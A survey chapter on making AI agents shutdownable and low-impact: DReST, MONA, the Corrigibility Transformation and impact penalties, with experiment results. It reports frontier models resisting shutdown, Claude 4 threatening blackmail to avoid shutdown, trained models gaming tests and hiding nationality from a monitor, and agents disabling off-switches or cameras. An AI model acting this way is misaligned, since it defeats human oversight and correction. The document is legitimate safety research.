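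The proposal depends on a behavioural definition of preference. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. Under an ordinary utility function, an agent lacks a preference only when two utilities are exactly equal, so adding a dollar to either option breaks the tie. Thornley's agents have what he calls a preferential gap, which can survive such a change. For example, a person torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may still be torn after one of the salaries rises by a dollar. His agents lack a preference between runs of different lengths, however much either run is improved. Such an agent won't give up anything to change when it shuts down, so it should leave the shutdown button alone if people make sure that it would always lose at least a little by interfering.

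*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward scheme called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, to produce the gap. DReST reduces the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. Suppose an agent plays two rounds, can make each one short or long, and can't remember the first when it plays the second. A round earns 1, or 0.9 if it repeats the earlier length. Always choosing "short" earns 1.9. Tossing a coin each time earns 1.95 on average, and no other policy available to the agent does better.

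Two measures show whether the training has worked:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · C(l) / C*(l)

Both sums run over every possible length l. P(l) is the probability that the agent's policy leads to length l, C(l) is the expected number of coins the agent collects in runs of that length, and C*(l) is the highest value of C(l) that any policy could achieve. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a neutrality of 1, and one that chooses the same length 90% of the time has a neutrality of about 0.47.

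The first experiments used simple agents in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares. Thornley and his co-authors report that these agents learned to be both useful and neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents with larger networks and to language models. In its gridworlds, the agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. DReST agents scored higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, by 11% with one standard learning algorithm (PPO) and 18% with another (A2C).

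The researchers then gave the trained language models an unfamiliar choice, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely option fell further. For Qwen it dropped from 59% to 1%, and for Llama it dropped from 53% to roughly zero. The averages are the more cautious measure, because a fully neutral agent would never make this trade, and one that made it with probability 0.30 at each of ten independent opportunities would make it at least once with probability 0.97. The researchers describe the results as early evidence about more advanced agents.

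Thorstad argues that neutrality makes an agent collect much less than it could. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a longer game offers 100. A neutral agent plays each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always chooses the longer game and collects 100. Both have perfect usefulness scores, because the formula compares each run only with other runs of the same length. If there were ten possible lengths and only one offered a large reward, the neutral agent would average little more than a tenth of that reward. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. How much this matters depends on the task. An agent assigned to close a road for an hour has no legitimate need to make its run longer, but one that should charge its battery before a long job does.

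*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) raises a different objection. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs decides as if it could not affect that length, so outcomes that depend on a very unlikely length can dominate its choice. Suppose the road agent will almost certainly shut down at 15:00 but has a one-in-a-million chance of running for ten years. If it could achieve something enormous in those ten years, it may spend part of the hour preparing for them. Neutrality about length therefore doesn't put a time limit on the goal. It also doesn't protect the road, because an agent that wants the surest closure still prefers a one-hour run with concrete to a one-hour run with cones.

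### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, limits how far ahead training looks and gets foresight from somewhere else. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise the reward for its next action plus the rewards it can expect afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, drop the later rewards and add a second term to the immediate one:

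π(s) = the action a that maximises r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward in state s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, and may spend months on the estimate, but must not base it on what happened after the agent acted. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

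MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action makes a later, undeserved reward possible. The researchers tested it in three cases. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the tests graded. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, for instance because they all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward and wrote better code. This pattern held on average over ten training runs with each method.

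In the second case, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Agents given ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet a monitor that checked the summaries found almost nothing to penalise. The tone of the summaries conveyed the nationality. For example, the model described a teacher with almost no spare income favourably when she was Welsh and sceptically when she was English. MONA agents scored about as well as an agent can without knowing the nationality, and switching the nationality barely affected their results.

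The third case was a gridworld in which agents earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that first blocked the camera could push in both blocks, gaining an extra point and losing only 0.2 points even if this took twenty extra steps. MONA agents left the camera alone, while agents with a longer optimisation horizon learned to block it. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the overseer's estimates. Agents then needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with large errors, there was a horizon length at which they performed well without tampering.

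The ban on using outcomes helped prevent cheating. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement of a loan summary with the result that a frozen copy of the decision-maker got from it, the model again learned to cheat by signalling nationality to the copy.

Both language-model tests had only two steps, and the programming model started from a prompt telling it to write bad code, so that training had something to improve. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as code that lists the expected test answers, and it excludes good strategies that no overseer would recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited. They also don't claim that it controls the goal, and they note that a model with a "character" acquired elsewhere in training might still carry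 out a long plan that MONA never rewarded.

In the road example, the approval term solves part of the problem that a fixed horizon creates. An overseer can mark the concrete down because it will still be there at 15:01, without giving the agent any stake in the score at that time. This works for damage the overseer can predict, but a drain failure three years later can't lower the mark, because marks mustn't depend on outcomes. The approval term is also in some tension with Carlsmith's warning about judges who reward apparent long-term benefit, because a MONA overseer does this. If the agent comes to share the overseer's aims instead of merely earning approval at each step, it has acquired a goal that extends well past the step.

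### A goal that accepts changes

Hudson assumes that designers will get some goals wrong and need to replace them. His Corrigibility Transformation converts almost any goal into a version that gives the agent no reason to resist a change of goal or a shutdown, provided the request comes through an approved channel.

The method first gives the agent a free option to reject such requests. It then estimates Q(s, a, reject), the total reward that the original goal would yield if the agent took action a in state s and rejected every request that arrived during the action. The new goal pays the agent for one step only:

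R = Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts requests, and Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them,

where δ is a small bonus. The agent chooses between actions as if no request could interrupt it, and then accepts requests because of the bonus.

The earlier road agent could lose six of its sixty minutes by locking out operators who might stop it. With an even chance that they stop it at the start, and a bonus of 1, its options look like this:

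| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Close the road, accept requests | 30 | 61 |
| Close the road, reject requests | 60 | 60 |
| Lock out the operators, accept requests | 54 | 55 |
| Lock out the operators, reject requests | 54 | 54 |

If the original agent couldn't freely reject requests, it would lock the operators out. With the new goal, it closes the road and accepts a request to stop. Hudson proves that the transformed goal doesn't reduce performance as long as no request arrives, provided that the original goal doesn't reward avoiding changes for its own sake and the agent's surroundings don't otherwise respond to which goal it has. He also gives the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so tampering with its own goal or beliefs comes too late to raise the reward. If the agent can block requests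 without losing any reward, it has no reason not to, so operators must ensure that disrupting their channel lowers its reward.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In one, an agent on its way to a target crossed tiles that could shut it down unless it disabled them first. Some tiles stood for approved requests and others for unapproved ones, and the agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved ones. The transformed agent usually did so. Agents given ordinary training, a small bonus for being changed, a large bonus, or a rule that forced them to accept almost never did. In the other gridworld, an agent picked fruit and would receive a new goal if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. The transformed agent behaved most like an agent that no one ever tried to change. Agents with a large bonus also did fairly well, but they often walked past ripe fruit to reach the supervised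 fruit and get changed. The 2026 conference version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds tests on language models that write code. Those tests show how a model acts when its prompt contains such a goal, but not whether training would instil one.

The transformed goal is myopic only in a formal sense. It rewards a single step, but the reward includes all the future value that the original goal assigns to that step. An agent whose original goal was to keep the road open forever would still guard the road, but would stop when somebody asked. The method therefore replaces a time limit with a dependable way to end the task, which somebody has to use in time. Hudson points out that permanent damage may happen before any correction arrives. For example, if the concrete is already setting when the official presses "stop", the road will stay blocked even though the agent stops.

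### Whether current agents stop

The clearest evidence about real systems comes from telling them to stop partway through a task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen leading language models this way. As Thorstad describes it, each model worked through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a notice said that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The study counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

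Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. A request to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined why the models resisted shutdown. By Thorstad's account, they tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained that the models could comply by continuing to request the next problem. It also disappeared when the models were told they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped.

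The second result helps distinguish persistence at a task from a long-term goal. An agent that resists because it has unfinished problems should stop resisting once it understands that stopping comes first. But an agent that wants something in the distant future has more to lose from being wiped than from being paused, so this explanation should have made it resist harder. The models resisted less, which suggests they were trying to finish the list. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a schemer would comply with any shutdown it believed was a test. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's group studied one task with no serious stakes, and that most of their thirteen models showed little sign of widespread resistance.

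A well-known test by Anthropic is harder to interpret. Claude 4 read fictional emails which implied that a supervisor would shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The threat doesn't show how far ahead its goal extended, because it would have a reason to keep running past 5 p.m. whether the goal covered that afternoon or the next century. To tell these apart, researchers would need something like the gold mine, where the agent can sacrifice its current task for a benefit that comes after the task ends. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed Fable 5.1, it mostly worked for as long as a job needed, even when they asked it to work much longer, so they saw no sign of an urge to keep running. But the shutdown tests and the experiments on the three training methods were too short to show whether a goal that begins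 within its limits stays there over days of continuous work.

An agent can break a time limit without having a long-term goal. Suppose the city's permit for the closure ends at 15:00 and the crew's repairs are unfinished. The road agent is then in much the same position as a model with problems left on its list, and it could keep the road shut until evening just by persisting with the task. The results for Grok 4 suggest that the order should state that stopping at 15:00 takes priority over finishing the repairs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result suggests that the order should also explain how to stop, which for this agent means collecting the cones.

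## Penalties for effects that outlast the task

An order that explains how to stop can get the cones off the road by 15:00, but it gives the agent no reason to use cones in the first place. An agent that pours concrete can stop on time too. An impact penalty supplies a reason by lowering the agent's score according to what it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

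r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state that the designers compare it with. The deviation measure d is the distance between these two states, and the weight β sets how much that distance matters relative to the task reward.

For the road, a single comparison at 16:00 is enough. The road would be open then without the agent, so the deviation is 0 if the agent used cones and collected them, and 1 if it poured concrete. The cones score 0.98 and the concrete 0.999 − β, so the agent uses cones once β exceeds 0.019. The same comparison at 14:30 would be useless because both barriers block the road then, as the city ordered, and so both have a deviation of 1. Any β above 0.999 would make the agent leave the road open.

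A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out too much, though it would be simpler than a penalty. Krakovna and her co-authors give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

### Choosing the weight

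Even cones leave some trace, such as a bus that runs late for the rest of the day. If their deviation is 0.01 instead of 0, they beat concrete when β is above about 0.0192, and they beat doing nothing, which scores 0, when β is below 98. That is a wide range, and the city could hardly miss it. For other tasks it may be narrow or empty. Let the plan that people want have utility u₁ and deviation d₁, and let a harmful plan have a higher utility u₂ and a higher deviation d₂. A suitable weight has to satisfy

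(u₂ − u₁) / (d₂ − d₁) < β < u₁ / d₁.

A penalty weight can permit the wanted plan and rule out the harmful one only if the wanted plan yields more utility per unit of deviation. This condition can fail for an agent that earns a point per paperclip. If a worldwide factory causes a million times the deviation of a workshop but makes a billion times as many paperclips, the agent will prefer the factory under any weight that permits the workshop.

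Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore put an upper limit on the task utility but not on the penalty. They want a task score close to the limit to be fairly easy to reach. Their formula, U = u − μR, has the same form as the one above, with μ as the weight and R as the measure of impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider finding the weight μ by trial. Designers could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. They don't think this is especially safe, because nobody knows how small the steps should be. The AI might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might then skip the whole safe range.

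### A world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. They write X for the event that it came on and ¬X for the event that it did not. To make both events possible, they send the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then be almost certain that it is on and still estimate what would have happened if the signal had failed.

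The two worlds will always differ in their details. Particles end up in different places, and in chaotic processes such as the weather, small differences grow. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The result matters a great deal, but the AI could not have predicted it, so Armstrong and Levinstein don't want it to count as high impact. They compare probabilities estimated in advance, and they describe each world coarsely, by the values of millions or even billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same list of values count as the same. If V is such a list, one possible penalty is

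R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)| over all lists V.

The variables on the list, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, don't have to matter to anyone. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them, and that avoiding this becomes harder as the list grows.

Taking the largest difference works well with a single variable, such as whether the road is open at 16:00. If the road has a 0.01 chance of being blocked without the agent and is certainly blocked after the agent pours concrete, R is 0.99. Cones leave the chance at 0.01, so R is 0. But the measure works poorly as the list grows. If the designers add fifty independent variables that the agent doesn't affect, each equally likely to be yes or no, the probability of every complete list shrinks by a factor of 2⁵⁰, and R for the concrete falls below 10⁻¹⁵. Adding up the differences over all lists and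 halving the total would keep it at 0.99. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the largest difference only as an example and mention that softer versions could also work, but with billions of variables, a softer version is necessary.

They also sketch a measure based on evidence. An ideal observer receives randomly chosen facts about the world fifty years later and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The fewer facts the observer needs, the greater the AI's impact.

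Any comparison of this kind also counts the effects that people want as impact. A closed road at 14:30 is strong evidence that the agent was on. Even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or later AI research, in which case no penalty weight would let the AI act and still have a low impact. One remedy is to compare only worlds where the task succeeded. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if it is off, a random pick replaces its advice. The designers compare the worlds with the AI on and off, given an announcement in both that the chosen stock outperformed all the others. Without the AI, that announcement has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The AI's good advice then no longer counts as impact, but its other effects still do.

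The same method works for the road. The city would compare worlds in which the road was closed from 14:00 to 15:00. In those worlds where the agent was off, someone else closed the road, perhaps the police, and after most such closures it is open at 16:00. The agent would match that outcome by closing the road with cones rather than concrete.

Some tasks have no ordinary equivalent. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs to aim a laser that deflects an asteroid, with each AI supplying one coordinate of the target. Each AI's goal covers only the case in which the other is off. The laser would miss in that case, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact and the AI has no reason to withhold it. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. This works only if neither can find out that the other is running. If two robots designed this way met, each would have to keep acting as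 if the other were off, and their behaviour would become unpredictable.

### Three baselines

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for the field, had already identified the choice of baseline as a difficulty in penalising large changes to the environment. The baseline is what designers measure changes against, so it determines which changes count as the agent's doing. Krakovna and her co-authors compare three baselines.

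The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began, so a penalty measured against it counts every change since then, whatever caused it. Inaction from the start is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted, so the penalty counts the total effect of the agent's actions. Inaction from the present step, or stepwise inaction, is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action, so the penalty counts only what that action changed.

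| Event | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the present step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain floods the road at 15:30 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| The agent's concrete is still there at 16:00 | Counts | Counts | Counted once, when the agent poured it |
| The agent clears a tree that fell at 13:50 | Does not count, since the road is clear again | Counts for as long as the tree would have lain there | Counts once, when the agent clears it |

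A starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with its task. Krakovna's group calls this interference and illustrates it with a conveyor-belt restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. The sushi cannot be restored once it is eaten, so the agent lowers its penalty by taking the dish away.

Using inaction from the start as the baseline removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too. But it can lead to offsetting, where an agent that has earned its reward for clearing the tree avoids further penalties by putting the tree back. Using inaction from the present step as the baseline penalizes each action only once, so the agent has no later penalty to avoid.

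This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent weakens the roadbed today, tomorrow's road looks normal, and by the time the road collapses, the baseline includes the collapse too. The researchers therefore simulate doing nothing for some time from both the state the agent's action produced and the state inaction would have produced. They compare the two futures at each later step and average the results, with a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ for the comparison k steps ahead. This weighting brings a time horizon back into the penalty. If a step is one day, γ is 0.99 and the roadbed stays repairable until it collapses three years later, the whole period after the collapse gets less than 0.00002 of the weight.

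### How far is too far to return?

The second choice is the deviation measure. The simplest measures ask how hard it would be to get from one state to another. Krakovna and her colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ_r to the power of N that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a reachability discount between 0 and 1. If y can never follow x, the reachability is 0. Unreachability, the first deviation measure, is the shortfall from 1:

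d = 1 − R(s_t; s′_t).

When the discount γ_r is 1, the number of steps needed to return to the baseline makes no difference, so the agent is penalized only for irreversible loss. A discount of 0.9 also penalizes reversible changes. For example, a baseline five steps away has a reachability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the penalty is 0.41.

| Steps needed to get back | Loss at γ_r = 1 | Loss at γ_r = 0.99 | Loss at γ_r = 0.9 |
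|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| No way back | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a discount of 1, the agent therefore gets no penalty for concrete that a crew could drill out in 500 minutes, although the city would call it lasting damage. At 0.9, the penalty is almost as large for a change that takes 50 minutes to reverse as for one that nobody can reverse. A discount of 0.99 per minute separates cones from concrete better. But the measure still counts only the steps needed to reach a state, and Krakovna's group points out that reaching a state can also reduce the agent's reward.

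These measures can also avoid the difficulty with deadlines. The designers can compute reachability at 15:00, when the agent is about to stop, and the result will reflect what people can do with the road later. The agent has no reason to stand guard until 18:00, because nothing that happens after the measurement changes its score.

### Tasks that need an irreversible step

The unreachability penalty fails when the job itself makes the baseline unreachable. Suppose the city also wants the agent to drill a sample out of the road surface during the closure. The original surface can't be restored, so the penalty measured against the undrilled road is 1 whether the agent uses cones or concrete. Cones score 0.98 − β and concrete scores 0.999 − β, so the agent pours concrete at every weight β for which it does the job at all.

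A reward for reversibility, which the agent receives for keeping its starting state within reach, has the same defect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that such a reward treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike. Once the agent has broken an egg to make an omelette, it has already lost the reward, so a fire would not reduce it further.

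Relative reachability, the second measure, looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0), summed over all states s,

where |S| is the number of states. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't cancel losses. Consider a tiny world in which the road surface is whole or drilled, the drains are sound or ruined, and the barrier is up or down. That makes eight states. Drilling and ruining the drains are irreversible, and γ_r is 1. From the baseline, the agent can reach all eight. After drilling it can reach four, a loss of 0.5. If it ruins the drains as well, it can reach only two, a loss of 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, but relative reachability charges an extra 0.25 for the drains.

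The extra penalty for ruining the drains shrinks with every irreversible step the job requires, because each step halves the number of states the agent can still reach. If the job requires five such steps, ruining the drains adds only 1/64, or about 0.016, to the penalty. With a weight of 1, that is less than the 0.019 the agent gains by using concrete. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, so that the penalty for ruining the drains need not shrink.

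### Preserving other goals

Attainable utility preservation, the third measure, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

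Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, so the baseline is inaction from the present step. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the road example, suppose the auxiliary goals are delivering parcels along the road, keeping its surface dry, and counting the birds above it, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Using concrete lowers the first two values to 2 and 9 and leaves the third at 10, a total change of 9. Dividing this by the scale of 30 and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.3λ. If using cones changes none of these values, the agent prefers cones once λ exceeds about 0.063.

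The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people want. Turner and his co-authors argue that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. In their factory example, broken equipment hampers every goal that involves making things, including the correct goal that the designers failed to write down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore also preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

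The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. An agent that expects a shutdown can preserve its ability to pursue every goal by hiding or disabling the switch, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize this. But people rarely mind if an agent becomes more capable of doing what they want, and Krakovna's group observes that an agent penalized for every change has less scope to make useful ones.

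The fourth measure rewards the agent for leaving future tasks possible. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and her colleagues reason that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. They add to the task reward

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N_i(s)], summed over possible future tasks i.

F(i) is the probability of task i, and N_i(s) is the number of steps needed to reach that task's goal from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. A reward for reversibility is the special case in which the only future task is to restore the starting state.

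On its own, this reward encourages interference, because uneaten sushi keeps more future tasks possible. The researchers therefore replace N_i(s) with the larger of N_i(s) and N_i(s′), where s′ is the state after inaction from the start. If inaction leaves a goal five steps away and γ is 0.9, that task is worth 0.59. Damage that puts the goal twenty steps away lowers the value to 0.12, but a shortcut that puts it two steps away leaves the value at 0.59. A goal that inaction puts out of reach is worth nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent gets no reward for saving the sushi. In worlds without chance events, the researchers prove that this change removes the incentive to interfere, and show that the resulting incentives match those of relative reachability.

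### Tests in gridworlds

To compare baselines and deviation measures, Krakovna's group trained Q-learning agents in three gridworlds. They scaled performance so that 1 meant desired behaviour and 0 meant undesired behaviour, and averaged it over 20 runs.

In the restaurant, the agent could reach its goal just as quickly with or without removing the sushi. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. Unreachability passed with all three, but with the starting-state baseline it passed only by accident, because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty never changed.

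The second world rewarded the agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. When the penalty used inaction from the start as its baseline, agents using discounted unreachability or relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, for a score of 0. With γ_r at 1 and only losses counted, they left the vase off the belt, because moving it was reversible and there was no penalty to offset. When the baseline was inaction from the present step, agents left the vase off the belt under every measure.

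In the third world, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could take the shortest route and push the box into a corner for good, or take a slightly longer one and push it aside. Both routes made the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, while the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored close to 1.

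These results show that the incentives predicted in theory do appear in trained agents. They are weaker evidence about whether designers could find a good value for the weight β, because the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that did best on a score that already counted the side effects. Designers wouldn't have such a score for a side effect they hadn't foreseen.

Turner and his colleagues used a single penalty weight of 0.67 and thirty random auxiliary goals in five small worlds, four of which came from other researchers. The agent was supposed to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

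| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, learned without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
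| Same, only losses counted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The version without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared each action with doing nothing for only one step. If the single auxiliary goal is staying on, with a discount of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would make it 250.

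Relative reachability did worse in this table, but the version tested used a baseline of inaction from the start and counted only losses. Turner and his co-authors expect it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. The experiment is thus better evidence for those two choices than for using goals instead of states. It also showed that as few as five random goals could be enough. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero and made the penalty equal to the scale. The agent would therefore have received 1 − λ, a negative reward, for succeeding.

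Krakovna and her colleagues set the weight of the future-task reward, β, to the highest value that still let the agent complete its task, a method that designers could copy. The first three worlds below resemble the earlier ones, except that the vase now stands on the shortest path. In the other two, the agent collects coins that vanish when it takes them, so the task itself is irreversible. The agent can save time in these worlds by pushing boxes against walls. The numbers are side effects per episode, or interference for the sushi world.

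| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward prevented damage only when the task needed no irreversible step. The exact calculation of future tasks ran out of memory with three coins. Estimating the values with a small neural network instead removed about two thirds of the side effects in that case.

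### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these have at most a few hundred arrangements that matter. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduces a harder test called SafeLife. It is a game with billions of possible states, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid comes alive or dies according to its neighbours. Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

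Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) made the attempt a year later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and this reward included no penalty for disturbing the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent's interference. Disturbing one green pattern typically added 4 to the score.

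Learning dozens of auxiliary goals would have taken far too long, so the researchers used one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It then learned its task with the penalty for the last 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent learned with PPO and had no penalty.

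| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The researchers also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks where little changed on its own, it limited side effects well, and in two of them it did better than attainable utility, though it earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. This penalty uses the starting-state baseline, and it fails for the same reason as in the restaurant example, because the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause.

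The higher reward in two tasks was unexpected, because Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. That may be true of an ideal agent, but a real one is still learning, and Turner and his co-authors suspect that the penalty happened to guide its learning. They were also surprised by the results with four and eight auxiliary goals, because in the gridworlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. The agent was still sensitive to the penalty's weight. At 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

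The researchers tested most of these agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects tended to rise but stayed below PPO's. The ultimate aim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was a penalty that carries over to "totally new applications", and new levels of one game are only a modest test of that. The SafeLife score also measures side effects only up to the end of the episode, so it doesn't measure whether the patterns an agent left behind would have survived long afterwards.

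### A weight that adjusts itself

Recent work has moved the same penalty to agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models, simple checks or anything else that gives an action a number. At each step the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default a₀ such as deferring to a person. The system then picks the action that maximises

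U(s, a) − λ_t · Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score for the action and q_i is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to agree about what is good. An action costs more the further their scores for it lie from their scores for the default.

The weight changes with experience. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and sets

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

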